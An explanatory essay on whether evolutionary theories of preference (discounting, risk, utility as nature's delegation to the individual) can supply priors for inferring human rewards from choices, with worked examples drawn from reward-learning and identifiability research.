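# Evolutionary theories of preference as priors for learning human rewards

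## The question and the ideas it rests on

Evolutionary theories of preference are attempts, mostly by economists and biologists, to derive what people want from the pressures of natural selection. They cover how people discount the future, their attitudes to risk, their concern with relative standing and several other features of human choice. Reward learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research in which a system infers what people want from their choices. Besides these choices, the system needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and how their wants lead to action. Evolutionary theories are one possible source of these assumptions.

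Suppose a person can have 100 dollars today or 120 dollars in a year, and takes the 100. A system that manages this person's savings has to interpret the choice, and the obvious interpretation is impatience. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2019) defines the required rate of return as the natural logarithm of the later sum divided by the earlier one, when the person finds the two equally good. Since ln(120/100) is about 0.18, this person requires a return of more than 0.18, or 20 percent in ordinary annual interest.

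That requirement may have little to do with impatience. A person who owes money on a credit card at 25 percent should take the 100 dollars and pay down the debt, because 100 dollars of debt would grow to 125 dollars over the year. A person who can borrow freely at 10 percent should wait for the 120 dollars however impatient they are, because they can borrow 100 dollars now, repay 110 and keep the difference. Cohen and colleagues conclude that when people borrow and lend at a single market rate, researchers can infer that rate from such choices, but little or nothing about how those people weigh the future. The date of a payment is also a poor guide to when the person will enjoy it. In the standard economic model, a 20-year-old who receives 100 dollars spreads it over a lifetime and spends about a penny more a day. When people do discount the future, the cause may be the chance of dying first,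 poor foresight, or pure time preference, which means giving an outcome less weight only because it comes later.

### Preferences and utility

Economists usually start from a preference ordering, a ranking in which a person can compare any two outcomes and, if they prefer A to B and B to C, also prefers A to C. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Utility is ordinal if only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 50, 1000 describe the same preferences. It is cardinal if the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers matter too. Only the zero point and the unit are then arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

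The gaps between utilities matter when a person chooses among gambles. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose a person must choose between a sure 40 dollars and a coin toss for 100 dollars or nothing. If utility equals the number of dollars, the toss has an expected utility of 50 and the sure money has a utility of 40, so the person takes the toss. If utility is the square root of the number of dollars, the toss has an expected utility of 5 and the sure money has a utility of about 6.3, so the person takes the sure money. The choices differ even though both functions rank 100 dollars above 40 and 40 above nothing.

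John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s when people can be described this way. Their theorem requires preferences over gambles to be complete and transitive, as above, and adds two conditions. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or bad that any chance of them, however small, would outweigh everything else. Independence requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. Anyone whose preferences meet all four conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some cardinal utility function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how machine learning adopted this picture, usually calling utility "reward".

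The theorem puts almost no limit on what the function contains, so it fits a miser and a philanthropist equally well. It also leaves open whether the numbers correspond to anything inside the person. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, set out three views. Utility may be only a summary of choices, or it may be "substantive", meaning measurable brain activity that drives choice. On the third view, utility is substantive and is also pleasure. They defend the substantive view and treat the link to pleasure as tentative. If they are right, a reward learner is estimating something that exists apart from the choices, and evidence about the brain could in principle improve the estimate.

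### Learning rewards from behaviour

Reward learning means inferring a function that scores outcomes or behaviour from human choices, comparisons or demonstrations. The learned function is the reward model. When the data are comparisons between two items, the usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents as the canonical way to build a reward model. Each item has a score r, and the probability that a person picks A over B is

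P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

If 100 dollars today has a score of 2 and 120 dollars in a year has a score of 1, the model predicts that a person takes the earlier money with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. The difference can also be estimated from choices. If a person takes the earlier money in 80 of 100 such choices, the best estimate is ln(80/20), about 1.39. Training a reward model amounts to doing this for many items at once. Each comparison adds a penalty of −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the option the person picked. With a difference of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked the higher-scoring option and 1.31 if they picked the other. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty.

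Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrated behaviour and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would be close to the best available. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats both comparisons and demonstrations as choices from a set of options. The person sees both options in a comparison, while the options in a demonstration are implicit and include everything the person could have done instead.

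They illustrate this with a small grid world that has a goal and a rug to avoid. Comparing two paths that both end at the goal gives information about the rug but not about the goal. A demonstration gives information about both, because many of the paths the person didn't choose never reach the goal. But nobody observes these implicit options, and a learner that gets them wrong may draw the wrong conclusion. For instance, years of bank records would serve as a demonstration of how someone values the future, but the learner would have to guess which loans the person could have had.

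Both methods need a choice model, the assumed link from a person's reward function and beliefs to the choices that a learner observes, mistakes included. Jeon and colleagues use the Boltzmann model:

P(c given r) = exp(β r(c)) / [the sum of exp(β r(c′)) over every option c′]

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 choices are random, and as β grows the person gets closer to always choosing the best option. With two options and β = 1, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. The formula makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, but it can't represent mistakes that consistently lean in one direction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to it for this reason, citing framing effects and the misjudgement of very high and very low probabilities.

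Developers use reward models after a language model has learned to predict text. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, the standard method was to learn the scores from human comparisons of answers. Developers now use other signals as well. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes human feedback, answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding, and rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model applies as a judge. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, describes replacing the conventional reward model with a language model that judges by rubrics and needs only a small set of human annotations. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model that judges each answer against a fixed reference, and a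 training system that converts the result into a Bradley-Terry win rate. A rubric reflects its writer's assumptions about what people want.

### Priors and Bayes' rule

A prior is the set of probabilities that a learner gives to hypotheses before it sees the data. Bayes' rule combines it with the choice model:

P(r given the choice) is proportional to P(the choice given r) × P(r)

Suppose the learner in the savings case considers two hypotheses. The person is either patient and counts money in a year at full value, or impatient and counts it at 70 percent, so that 120 dollars in a year is worth 84 today. If β is 0.05 per dollar, the patient person takes the 100 dollars today with probability 0.27 and the impatient person with probability 0.69.

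Now add the credit card debt at 25 percent. For the patient person, 100 dollars today is worth the 125 dollars that it saves in a year, and the probability of taking it rises to 0.56. For the impatient person it stays at 0.69, because 125 dollars in a year counts for only 87.50 today and the money is worth more spent at once. A single choice of the 100 dollars has these effects:

| Probability of impatience before the choice | Choice model | Probability of impatience after the choice |
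|---|---|---|
| 50% | no debt | 72% |
| 10% | no debt | 22% |
| 50% | debt at 25 percent | 55% |
| 10% | debt at 25 percent | 12% |

More data can overcome a prior. Without debt, five such choices in a row raise even the 10 percent prior above 90 percent. But if the person is patient and in debt, and the learner's model leaves out the debt, a long enough run of choices makes the learner practically certain, and wrong, that the person is impatient. This is misspecification, a mismatch between the choice model a learner assumes and the way people actually choose, and more data doesn't fix it. Data also can't distinguish between two hypotheses when each choice is equally probable under both. The odds between them stay where the prior put them, so the answer depends on the source of the prior.

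Few working systems carry out the full calculation. Jeon and colleagues note that it is often intractable, so researchers approximate it or look for the reward function that makes the data most probable. Assumptions still enter, because the learner can represent only some reward functions and its training reaches some of those more easily than others.

### Selection among utility functions

The models relevant here treat natural selection as competition between types. A type is a line of descent whose members inherit the same tendencies. Its fitness is its long-run reproductive success, measured by expected offspring or by the growth rate of its numbers. In an example from Robson and Robalino, option A yields one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, for an average of 5/3. Option B reverses the probabilities and averages 4/3. A type whose members have a utility function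 that ranks A above B therefore grows by a factor of 5/3 in each generation, while a type with the opposite ranking grows by 4/3.

The ratio of the type that prefers A to the other type grows by a quarter every generation. If they start in equal numbers and each individual's luck is independent of everyone else's, the type that prefers A makes up about 90 percent of a large population after ten generations. If it starts as one individual in a thousand, it becomes the majority after about 31 generations. Because small differences in growth compound, the fastest-growing type comes to dominate whatever the starting mixture.

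Alger (2022) recalls in *Evolutionarily stable preferences* that economists long took the distribution of preferences in a population as fixed and worked out what people with those preferences would do. In the newer evolutionary models, individuals inherit preferences that determine their choices, and those choices determine how many descendants inherit the same preferences. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, argued for such foundations but denied that they flatly contradict the usual practice of taking preferences as given. The axioms of expected utility allow any attitude to risk and any ranking of goods, whereas evolutionary models favour some utility functions over others according to how fast the population carrying them grows. This gives a reward learner a principled candidate for a prior.

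Selection acts on utility functions only through behaviour. Two functions that produced the same choices in every situation our ancestors met would have had the same fitness, even if they would produce different choices in modern situations, such as deciding whether to borrow on a credit card. Robson and Robalino address the separate question of why selection would produce a utility function at all, instead of a set of fixed responses, and treat it as a problem of delegation to a better-informed agent.

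### The argument in four premises

The case for building evolutionary theory into a reward learner rests on four premises:

1. Choices underdetermine rewards: even unlimited data on what people choose would leave many reward functions standing.
2. Selection favours utility functions of a particular form, such as a certain rate of discounting or a certain attitude to risk.
3. Living people have utility functions of that form.
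4. That form is what a reward learner should recover.

If all four premises hold, a learner should start by assigning a high probability to reward functions of the evolved form. The claim about underdetermination is largely mathematical, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that even a preference for simple explanations cannot rule out the hypothesis that people act to frustrate their own wants. The claim about selection depends on models of ancestral populations, and the claim about living people depends on experiments and records of behaviour. The fourth premise concerns what a learner ought to aim at, so evidence of these kinds cannot establish it.

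The main rival target is a person's reflective values, meaning what the person would endorse if they were fully informed, had corrected their errors and had thought carefully. These can differ from the preferences that drive choice. Cohen and colleagues quote David Hume, who wrote that when he considers an action a year away, "I always resolve to prefer the greater good", but that as the moment approaches, a new inclination towards the present good makes the resolution hard to keep. Hume called this a "natural infirmity" and wrote of trying to get free of it. Even if selection completely explained the inclination, a learner that recovered it would have an accurate account of what moved Hume but would still be serving an inclination he was trying to overcome.

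Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a broader version of the objection. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and expected utility theory does not specify which preferences are acceptable. Lambert likewise cites work in development economics that connects the use of revealed preferences with Hume's other warning, that what is the case does not by itself establish what ought to be.

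The fourth premise still has much in its favour. On reflection, people endorse many of the wants that selection plausibly produced, such as those for food, company and the safety of their children. Reflective values are also hard to observe, and a learner that overrides people's actual choices in the name of those values may serve its designers' opinions instead. If an inherited impatience explains why the person took the 100 dollars, the evolutionary derivation doesn't settle what the savings system should do. The system could count the impatience among the person's wants and keep the money within reach, or count it as a source of error and suggest an account that is harder to draw on.

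## Why choices alone do not reveal what a person wants

Even perfect predictions of a person's choices in every possible situation would not reveal what the person wants, because choices depend both on wants and on how the person acts on them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the second part the planner. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. The planner includes all of the person's skill, mistakes and biases. A learner has only the policy, and has to infer both the planner and the reward function from it.

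### One pattern of behaviour, many explanations

Take a person who always chooses 100 dollars today over 120 dollars in a year. At least three explanations fit this behaviour perfectly:

| Planner | Reward for taking the 100 dollars | Reward for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-rational: picks the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
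| Indifferent: takes the 100 dollars whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

Any behaviour, however complicated, fits several combinations of planner and reward function. If the person's actual choice in each situation has a reward of 1 and every other option has a reward of 0, a planner that picks the highest immediate reward reproduces the behaviour exactly. An anti-rational planner, which picks the lowest, also reproduces it if the rewards are reversed. An indifferent planner produces the behaviour whatever the rewards are, so it is compatible with any reward function.

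The essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that two physics theories that always make the same predictions are equally useful in practice. Reward functions that predict the same choices can differ in usefulness, because a system acts on the one it learns. A savings system should help the person get money sooner under the first explanation and make them wait under the second, while under the third it has no reason to do anything. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever the system does, some reward function that fits the behaviour would make its shortfall at least half the worst possible.

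When several explanations fit the same data, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A program that produces a planner and a reward function needs only a short extra instruction, to apply the planner to the reward function, to produce the policy. So no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. The three explanations in the table are among the simplest available because they need little more than the policy and a short instruction such as "reward whatever the policy does". Reversing the signs of the person's true planner and reward function also takes only a short instruction, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the true one. A system that adopted the reversed pair would work directly against the person.

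The proof assumes a programming language in which these instructions are short. Someone could design a language that expresses the true explanation in a single character, but only if they already knew that explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any sensible explanation is much more complex than the three in the table, because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The problem of reversed signs doesn't depend on this conjecture.

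### What remains uncertain when the choice model is right

Working systems avoid these explanations by assuming a choice model from the start. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly what this assumption leaves uncertain for three common models: perfectly optimal choice, the Boltzmann model, and the closely related maximal causal entropy model. They consider sequences of choices in which each action affects what happens next. The discount factor γ is the weight of a reward one period away relative to the same reward now.

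Even if the Boltzmann model is exactly right and the learner knows the whole policy, the learner can't detect two kinds of difference between reward functions. The first concerns chance, such as whether a reward belongs to a lottery ticket or to its prizes, when the average is the same. The second, called potential shaping, concerns the timing of rewards. Suppose γ is 0.95 per year, and that entering some situation brings a reward of 950 while leaving it a year later brings a penalty of 1,000. When the person enters, the later penalty counts for 0.95 × 1,000 = 950, so the two cancel and the person makes the same choices with or without them.

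This does no harm if the system uses the learned reward function in the same environment with the same discount factor, because every reward function that fits the choices then ranks all policies the same way. But if the system plans with a discount factor of 0.90, the later penalty counts for only 900, and entering the situation appears to bring a gain of 50. With a reward of 950,000 and a penalty of a million, the apparent gain would be 50,000, and the choices don't limit how large these amounts can be.

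Skalse and Abate prove the general version. If the person's actions affect what happens next at all, then any change in the discount factor, however small, leaves reward functions that fit the behaviour but differ as much as their measure of distance allows. The same holds for any change in how the environment responds to actions. This is a worst case, and a learner might not choose such a reward function. A prior that gave low probability to huge gains and losses that happen to cancel would make that choice less likely.

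A person who always chooses optimally reveals which actions are best but usually not how the others rank. The learner therefore gets less information from them than from someone whose mistakes follow the Boltzmann pattern.

### A gym membership

All this assumes a constant discount factor (exponential discounting). Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. It gives a reward t periods away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and more slowly later. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give an example with k = 1. A person can buy a gym membership, for a reward of −1, or go home, for a reward of 0. After buying, they can exercise, for a reward of −16 followed by 30 one period later, or go home.

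Before buying, the plan to buy and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is better than going home. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. What the person does depends on how they handle this reversal. A resolute person sticks to the original plan. A naive person doesn't foresee the change of mind, while a sophisticated person does and plans around it.

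Now suppose that a learner wrongly assumes a constant discount factor:

| Person | Behaviour | Do the true rewards fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Buys and exercises | Yes, for example with γ = 0.9 |
| Sophisticated | Goes home without buying | Yes, for example with γ = 0.5 |
| Naive | Buys, then goes home | No, whatever the value of γ |

This learner assumes that the naive person chose to buy a membership and then chose not to use it. If going home counts as 0 both times, the purchase led to nothing else of value, so the learner infers that buying must itself have a reward of at least 0, when the true reward is −1. Even a learner that allows for random mistakes, using the Boltzmann model and a constant discount factor, infers that buying has a positive reward if the person buys a membership and stays at home in most years. A system that acted on this inference would renew the membership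 every year.

A learner that used the right discount function would avoid this mistake but still would not know what the person wants. Skalse and Abate show that a hyperbolic discounter's choices generally fit several reward functions, and that the best actions for someone with a constant discount factor differ between those functions. This holds for all three kinds of person, in nearly every task of limited length where actions matter, unless the constant factor equals the weight the person gives to the next period. Hume wanted to follow his calmer judgement about actions a year away. If a learner tried to help him by removing the steep early discounting and keeping the rest of his wants, it could not infer the reward function it needed from his choices.

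### How wrong the choice model can be

Every choice model is wrong to some degree, but some errors matter more than others. Skalse and Abate show that a learner with the Boltzmann model still finds the best policy if the person's most likely action in each situation is the best one, whatever other mistakes they make. To rank all policies correctly, the learner can be wrong only about β, the person's reliability. These guarantees do not extend to a learner that assumes perfect optimality. The first guarantee may also fail when a person has a systematic bias, because their most likely action may not be the best one, as with the naive gym member. Skalse and Abate also report that even a mildly wrong discount factor can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function.

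Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they first prove a pessimistic result. They measure the error in the choice model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model gives the person's actions their true probabilities and grows as the model's probabilities get further from the true ones. They prove that when actions vary continuously, then for any set of observations there is a possible person whose behavior differs very little from the learner's model in every situation, but whose true reward function is very far from the one the learner infers. To construct this person, they change the probabilities of exactly those actions that the learner happened to observe, a coincidence they consider unlikely in practice.

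Their main result rules out such cases by assuming strong log-concavity, a condition on how smoothly the probability of each action changes as the reward function changes. On average over possible data sets,

squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × divergence between the person and the model

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. A better choice model then guarantees a smaller maximum error. For a person with discount factor γ and a learner that assumes γ′, they also show that

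divergence ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ′ − γ| / [(1 − γ′)(1 − γ)]

With two actions, a largest reward of 1, a true discount factor of 0.90 and an assumed one of 0.95, the bound on the divergence is 40. At that divergence, the person's actions would typically be e⁴⁰ times as likely as the model implied, so for patient people the guarantee allows almost any error.

Hong and colleagues' experiments are more reassuring than this bound. In small grid worlds, a simulated person could stop at a nearby reward of 1 or take a riskier path to a larger reward, whose size the learner had to infer. The error in the learner's estimate grew gradually as the person was made more short-sighted than the learner assumed. Ten real people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the learner had to infer the pad's position. The players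 tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error shrank as the researchers shifted the learner's model of the players' choices from near-perfect play towards a model trained on their own moves.

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which is false in most real cases, and never establish when strong log-concavity holds. They also point out that two reward functions can have similar parameters and still lead to very different behaviour. The experiments avoid some of these difficulties because the learner has to infer only a single number, such as the position of the pad. The results give reason to expect gradual errors in such narrow tasks, but a learner that has to infer a whole reward function and use it elsewhere faces the ambiguities that Skalse and Abate describe.

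*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested a wider range of biases. It used simulated people because nobody has independent access to a real person's reward function. The simulations covered eight kinds of irrationality, including hyperbolic discounting, optimism and an illusion of control over random events. They ran in 20 small random environments, each with ten situations, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The learner applied Bayes' rule exactly, so any failure came from the behaviour or from the choice model.

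When a learner used the Boltzmann model, which treats a biased person as merely noisy, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the data and kept its prior. In one example, a short-sighted person in a grid world walks to a small nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away. The learner assumes they saw both and concludes that the larger reward is not worth much more. The learner often did much better than with the Boltzmann model when it assumed the right kind of bias, even if it had the strength wrong. It also did better when it assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness. This is encouraging for evolutionary theory, which may predict the form of a bias more reliably than its size in a particular person.

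### What mistakes can reveal

Chan and colleagues also found that biased people can be easier to learn from than rational ones. When the learner knew the correct choice model and saw 30 steps of behaviour, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality, each at its most informative strength, revealed the reward function better than perfect rationality did. The exception was a bias based on prospect theory, which describes how people weigh gains and losses.

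In a driving simulation, a driver had to merge into traffic, and a learner had to infer which of four reward functions the driver had, starting with a probability of 25 percent for each. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the learner gained almost no information. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the learner typically raised the probability of the true reward function to about 50 percent. Mistakes can therefore help a learner infer what a person wants, provided that the mistakes depend on what the person wants and the learner understands them.

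People also make mistakes because they are still discovering what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person who improves by trying options and experiencing the rewards, while a separate learner sees only the person's choices. They first assume only that the person has "no regret", meaning that the average gap between the person's rewards and those from always taking the best option shrinks to zero. The learner can then do almost as well as the person by copying the person's latest choice, but no method can reliably determine what the other options are worth. For example, someone who always watches thrillers may dislike all other films or like all films equally.

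The second kind of person forms estimates that approach the true rewards and chooses among options according to the Boltzmann model. The learner can recover this person's whole reward function from how often they pick each option. Suppose β is 1 and the person watches thrillers 70 percent of the time, comedies 20 percent and westerns 10 percent. The learner takes the natural logarithm of each share and subtracts the average of the three logarithms, which gives rewards of about 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88. The learner needs to know β, because if it were 2, the differences between the rewards would be half as large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this method shrinks towards zero under suitable conditions, including that the person keeps trying every option. Their results are theorems, without experiments on people, and they acknowledge that the Boltzmann model doesn't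 capture the limits of human reasoning.

### Learning the biases from data

If a wrong choice model does so much damage, a learner might try to learn the model along with the rewards. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with 12 kinds of simulated people. There were six types, each with and without random noise: rational, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, and naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. Each simulated person moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. The learner used a neural network to model how these people planned.

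The researchers gave each method 8,000 examples of behaviour. One method used 7,000 examples with known rewards to learn how the person planned, and then inferred the rewards in the other 1,000. Another had no known rewards. It began with a network trained to imitate a rational planner, and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The researchers scored each method by how much true reward a perfect planner would earn if it used the inferred rewards:

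| Method | Average share of the highest possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume a rational person | 67.0% |
| Assume the Boltzmann model | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn both together, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learn both together, without that start | 2.6% |

The result in the last row comes close to demonstrating Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. When the simulated person was rational, this method was almost useless for finding out what they wanted, even though it correctly predicted 72 percent of their actions in new grids, compared with 64 percent for the version that started from a rational planner.

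When people were rational, an exact planner in place of the neural network earned 98 percent of the possible reward, while the two successful methods for learning biases earned 87 and 89 percent. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using a neural network outweighed the gain from learning the biases, although networks have improved greatly since 2019. A more lasting difficulty is that they assume a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, while noting that real people probably have different biases in different tasks.

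### Where the missing assumptions could come from

Inferring what a person wants from their choices requires assumptions about which rewards people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, can't be learned from behaviour alone. People constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people already share such assumptions.

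A learner must at least assume that people usually pursue what they want rather than frustrate it. Shah and colleagues built this assumption into their experiment by starting from a rational planner. The learner also needs information about the kinds of systematic mistakes people make, and a prior over which reward functions are plausible when several fit the behaviour equally well.

Stated judgements are one source of evidence about what a person wants. If the naive gym member says that they wish they had exercised, the learner has a reason to treat the wasted membership as a mistake. But speaking is also behaviour, and an anti-rational planner could produce the same words, so the learner has to assume that people mostly mean what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people describe their own values.

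Combining several kinds of feedback can expose errors that would go unnoticed with only one. The gym member's purchases suggest that they value the membership itself. If they compared a year of exercise with a year of unused membership, they might clearly prefer the exercise. From this conflict, the learner could infer that at least one of its choice models is wrong, but not which one.

Psychological experiments are the most obvious source for the biases a learner should assume. They can measure biases directly because the experimenter controls the options, delays and probabilities. But they still depend on a judgement about what participants want, usually that participants prefer more money to less. Chan and colleagues warn that experimenters who are wrong about which biases affect people's choices and reports will also be wrong about people's true preferences.

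Evolutionary theory could in principle inform both the planner and the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann consider one version, in which apparent biases were efficient ways of making decisions in ancestral environments. They accept that this could provide priors about human planners, but think it would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that the approach equates what people want with what evolution selects for, and they firmly deny that the two match. This objection is strong against a learner that treats fitness as what people want, but weaker against theories in which selection gives people wants of their own, such as wanting food or status, that only tended to promote fitness in the past. Those theories need an explanation of why selection would work through wants at all.

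## Why natural selection would build a utility function

People want food, sex, warmth and prestige for their own sake, and as incomes rose in the demographic transition they had fewer children. An animal could in principle inherit a fixed response to every situation and have no wants, or it could want only descendants and work out the rest for itself. Economists explain why people do neither by distinguishing what an individual can learn in one lifetime from what only many generations of selection can reveal.

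### The owner and the manager

A firm's owner cannot watch its daily operation, so the owner ties the manager's pay to profit and leaves most decisions to the manager. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, with the owner as principal and the manager as agent. In 1994 the game theorist Kenneth Binmore proposed seeing nature as a principal and the individual as its agent. This is a metaphor, since nobody designs the agent, but competition between types of individual produces wants that look as if someone had chosen them to maximize the number of descendants. How far genes or learning determine a person's wants is a separate question.

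Natural selection reflects facts that no individual could discover in time, such as the long-run benefits of a balanced diet, because it draws on the experience of many generations. An individual can see conditions that are too recent or too local for selection to have acted on, such as where the fruit is this week. An inherited utility function combines both kinds of information, because it ranks the outcomes and the individual works out how to reach them.

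Robson and Robalino put this into a model of foraging. An individual divides time among several foods and chooses a place to look for each. Luck averages out over many attempts, so the amount of each food is the share of time spent on it multiplied by the chance of finding it at the chosen place. The rate at which offspring arrive rises with the amount of every food. Suppose, for illustration, that there are two foods and

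offspring rate = √(amount of fish) + √(amount of nuts)

The square roots favour a mixed diet. If the chance of finding fish is 0.6 in the river and the chance of finding nuts is 0.2 in the woods, the best plan is to spend three quarters of the time fishing, which gives √0.45 + √0.05, or about 0.89. If these chances had stayed the same for long enough, selection could have made the plan itself innate. But if the fish move to a lake, an individual born with that plan keeps fishing in an empty river and gets only √0.05, about 0.22. An individual who inherits the formula as a utility function and tries to maximize it follows the fish and gets 0.89 again.

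Robson adds that a utility function requires an animal to inherit less information. An animal that inherited the right choice for every pair among 100 foods would need 4,950 separate rules. With a utility function, it needs 100 numbers and a way to compare them. The animal must still learn how likely each option is to succeed, and animals can be good at this. In a 1978 experiment that Robson describes, great tits chose repeatedly between two options with unknown chances of success. They gave up some reward early on to learn which was better, and came within 5 percent of the highest reward theoretically possible.

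### Why offspring are a poor guide

The utility function in the foraging model depends on food, even though selection depends on offspring. This is because one lifetime contains too few births for an individual to learn which choices to repeat by counting the offspring each produced.

Robson and Robalino show this with the two options from the earlier example of competing types. Each option produces either one or two offspring, and the chance of two is 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. Suppose an individual tries each option once, commits to the one that produced more offspring, and tosses a coin if they tie. A produces more offspring with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The options also tie with probability 4/9, and the individual then picks A half the time. The individual therefore picks the better option with a probability of only 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3.

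After committing to an option, learners average 14/9 offspring, compared with 15/9 for individuals that inherit a preference for A. At that rate, the inheritors double their numbers relative to the learners about every ten generations. To be right 95 percent of the time, a learner would have to see 12 outcomes of each option. Meals come far more often than births, so an individual has much more to learn from if its wants concern food.

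Robson compares the utility function to the scoring system of the chess program Deep Blue. The program could search only a limited number of moves ahead, so it scored the positions it reached by the pieces left on the board and their arrangement. Such scores can come from a statistical analysis of many complete games, which shows how much each piece contributes to the chance of winning. Robson likens food, sex and prestige to the pieces, and having descendants to winning.

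### Utility makes up for what the individual misunderstands

*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) shows that if individuals knew exactly how every action affected their number of descendants, a utility function that rewarded only descendants would do strictly better than one that also rewarded eating or sex. Real individuals know far less, and selection cannot easily supply the missing knowledge. A small mutation can slightly increase an animal's liking for carrots, but building in an understanding of vitamin A and its effects on the body would take a vast number of coordinated changes.

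In their model, an individual can accept or refuse an opportunity, such as a risky meal. Accepting leads to survival with probability p and refusing with probability q. The individual sees imperfect signals of both and has to interpret all signals by the same rule, however reliable they are. Survival has a utility of 1, and eating may have a utility of its own, y. The individual eats if y plus the estimated value of p − q is above zero. Selection favours the y at which

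the average true value of p − q, in cases where the individual estimates it at −y, is 0

In other words, the individual should be undecided in exactly those cases where eating and refusing are on average equally good.

In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the individual perceives it correctly. The true q is always 1/3, but the individual's impression of it is pure noise, also spread evenly from 0 to 1. When the two seem equal, p averages 1/2, so eating is really better by 1/6. Selection therefore favours a taste for eating, and the best value of y is 1/3. The chances of survival work out as follows, with two further rows for an individual who knows the true q:

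| Knowledge of the risk of refusing | Utility of eating (y) | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.0% |
| None | 1/3 | 52.5% |
| Exact | 0 | 55.6% |
| Exact | 1/3 | 50.0% |

The taste for eating offsets almost half of the loss caused by ignorance. But an individual who has inherited this taste and then learns the truth about refusing does worse than one who stays ignorant, because the taste corrects for an error the individual no longer makes. The individual eats no matter how dangerous the meal is. Modern people know much more about nutrition and disease than their ancestors did, so some of their inherited wants may also correct for errors they no longer make.

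Utility should therefore reflect only the part of an action's fitness value that the individual fails to understand. Courtship is important for reproduction, but it needs no utility of its own if the individual enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to it. Only errors in close decisions matter. Suppose the true advantage of eating averages 0.1 plus half of the individual's estimate. An individual who estimates the advantage at 0.8 is too optimistic, because it averages 0.5. But when the estimate is −0.2, eating and refusing are equally good on average, so selection favours adding 0.2 to the utility of eating, even if the individual is too optimistic most of the time.

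The evolved push toward a behavior is stronger when the individual has worse information about whether to do it. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of blinking, which people can suppress for only a few seconds. People are unlikely ever to have reliable information that they should stop blinking.

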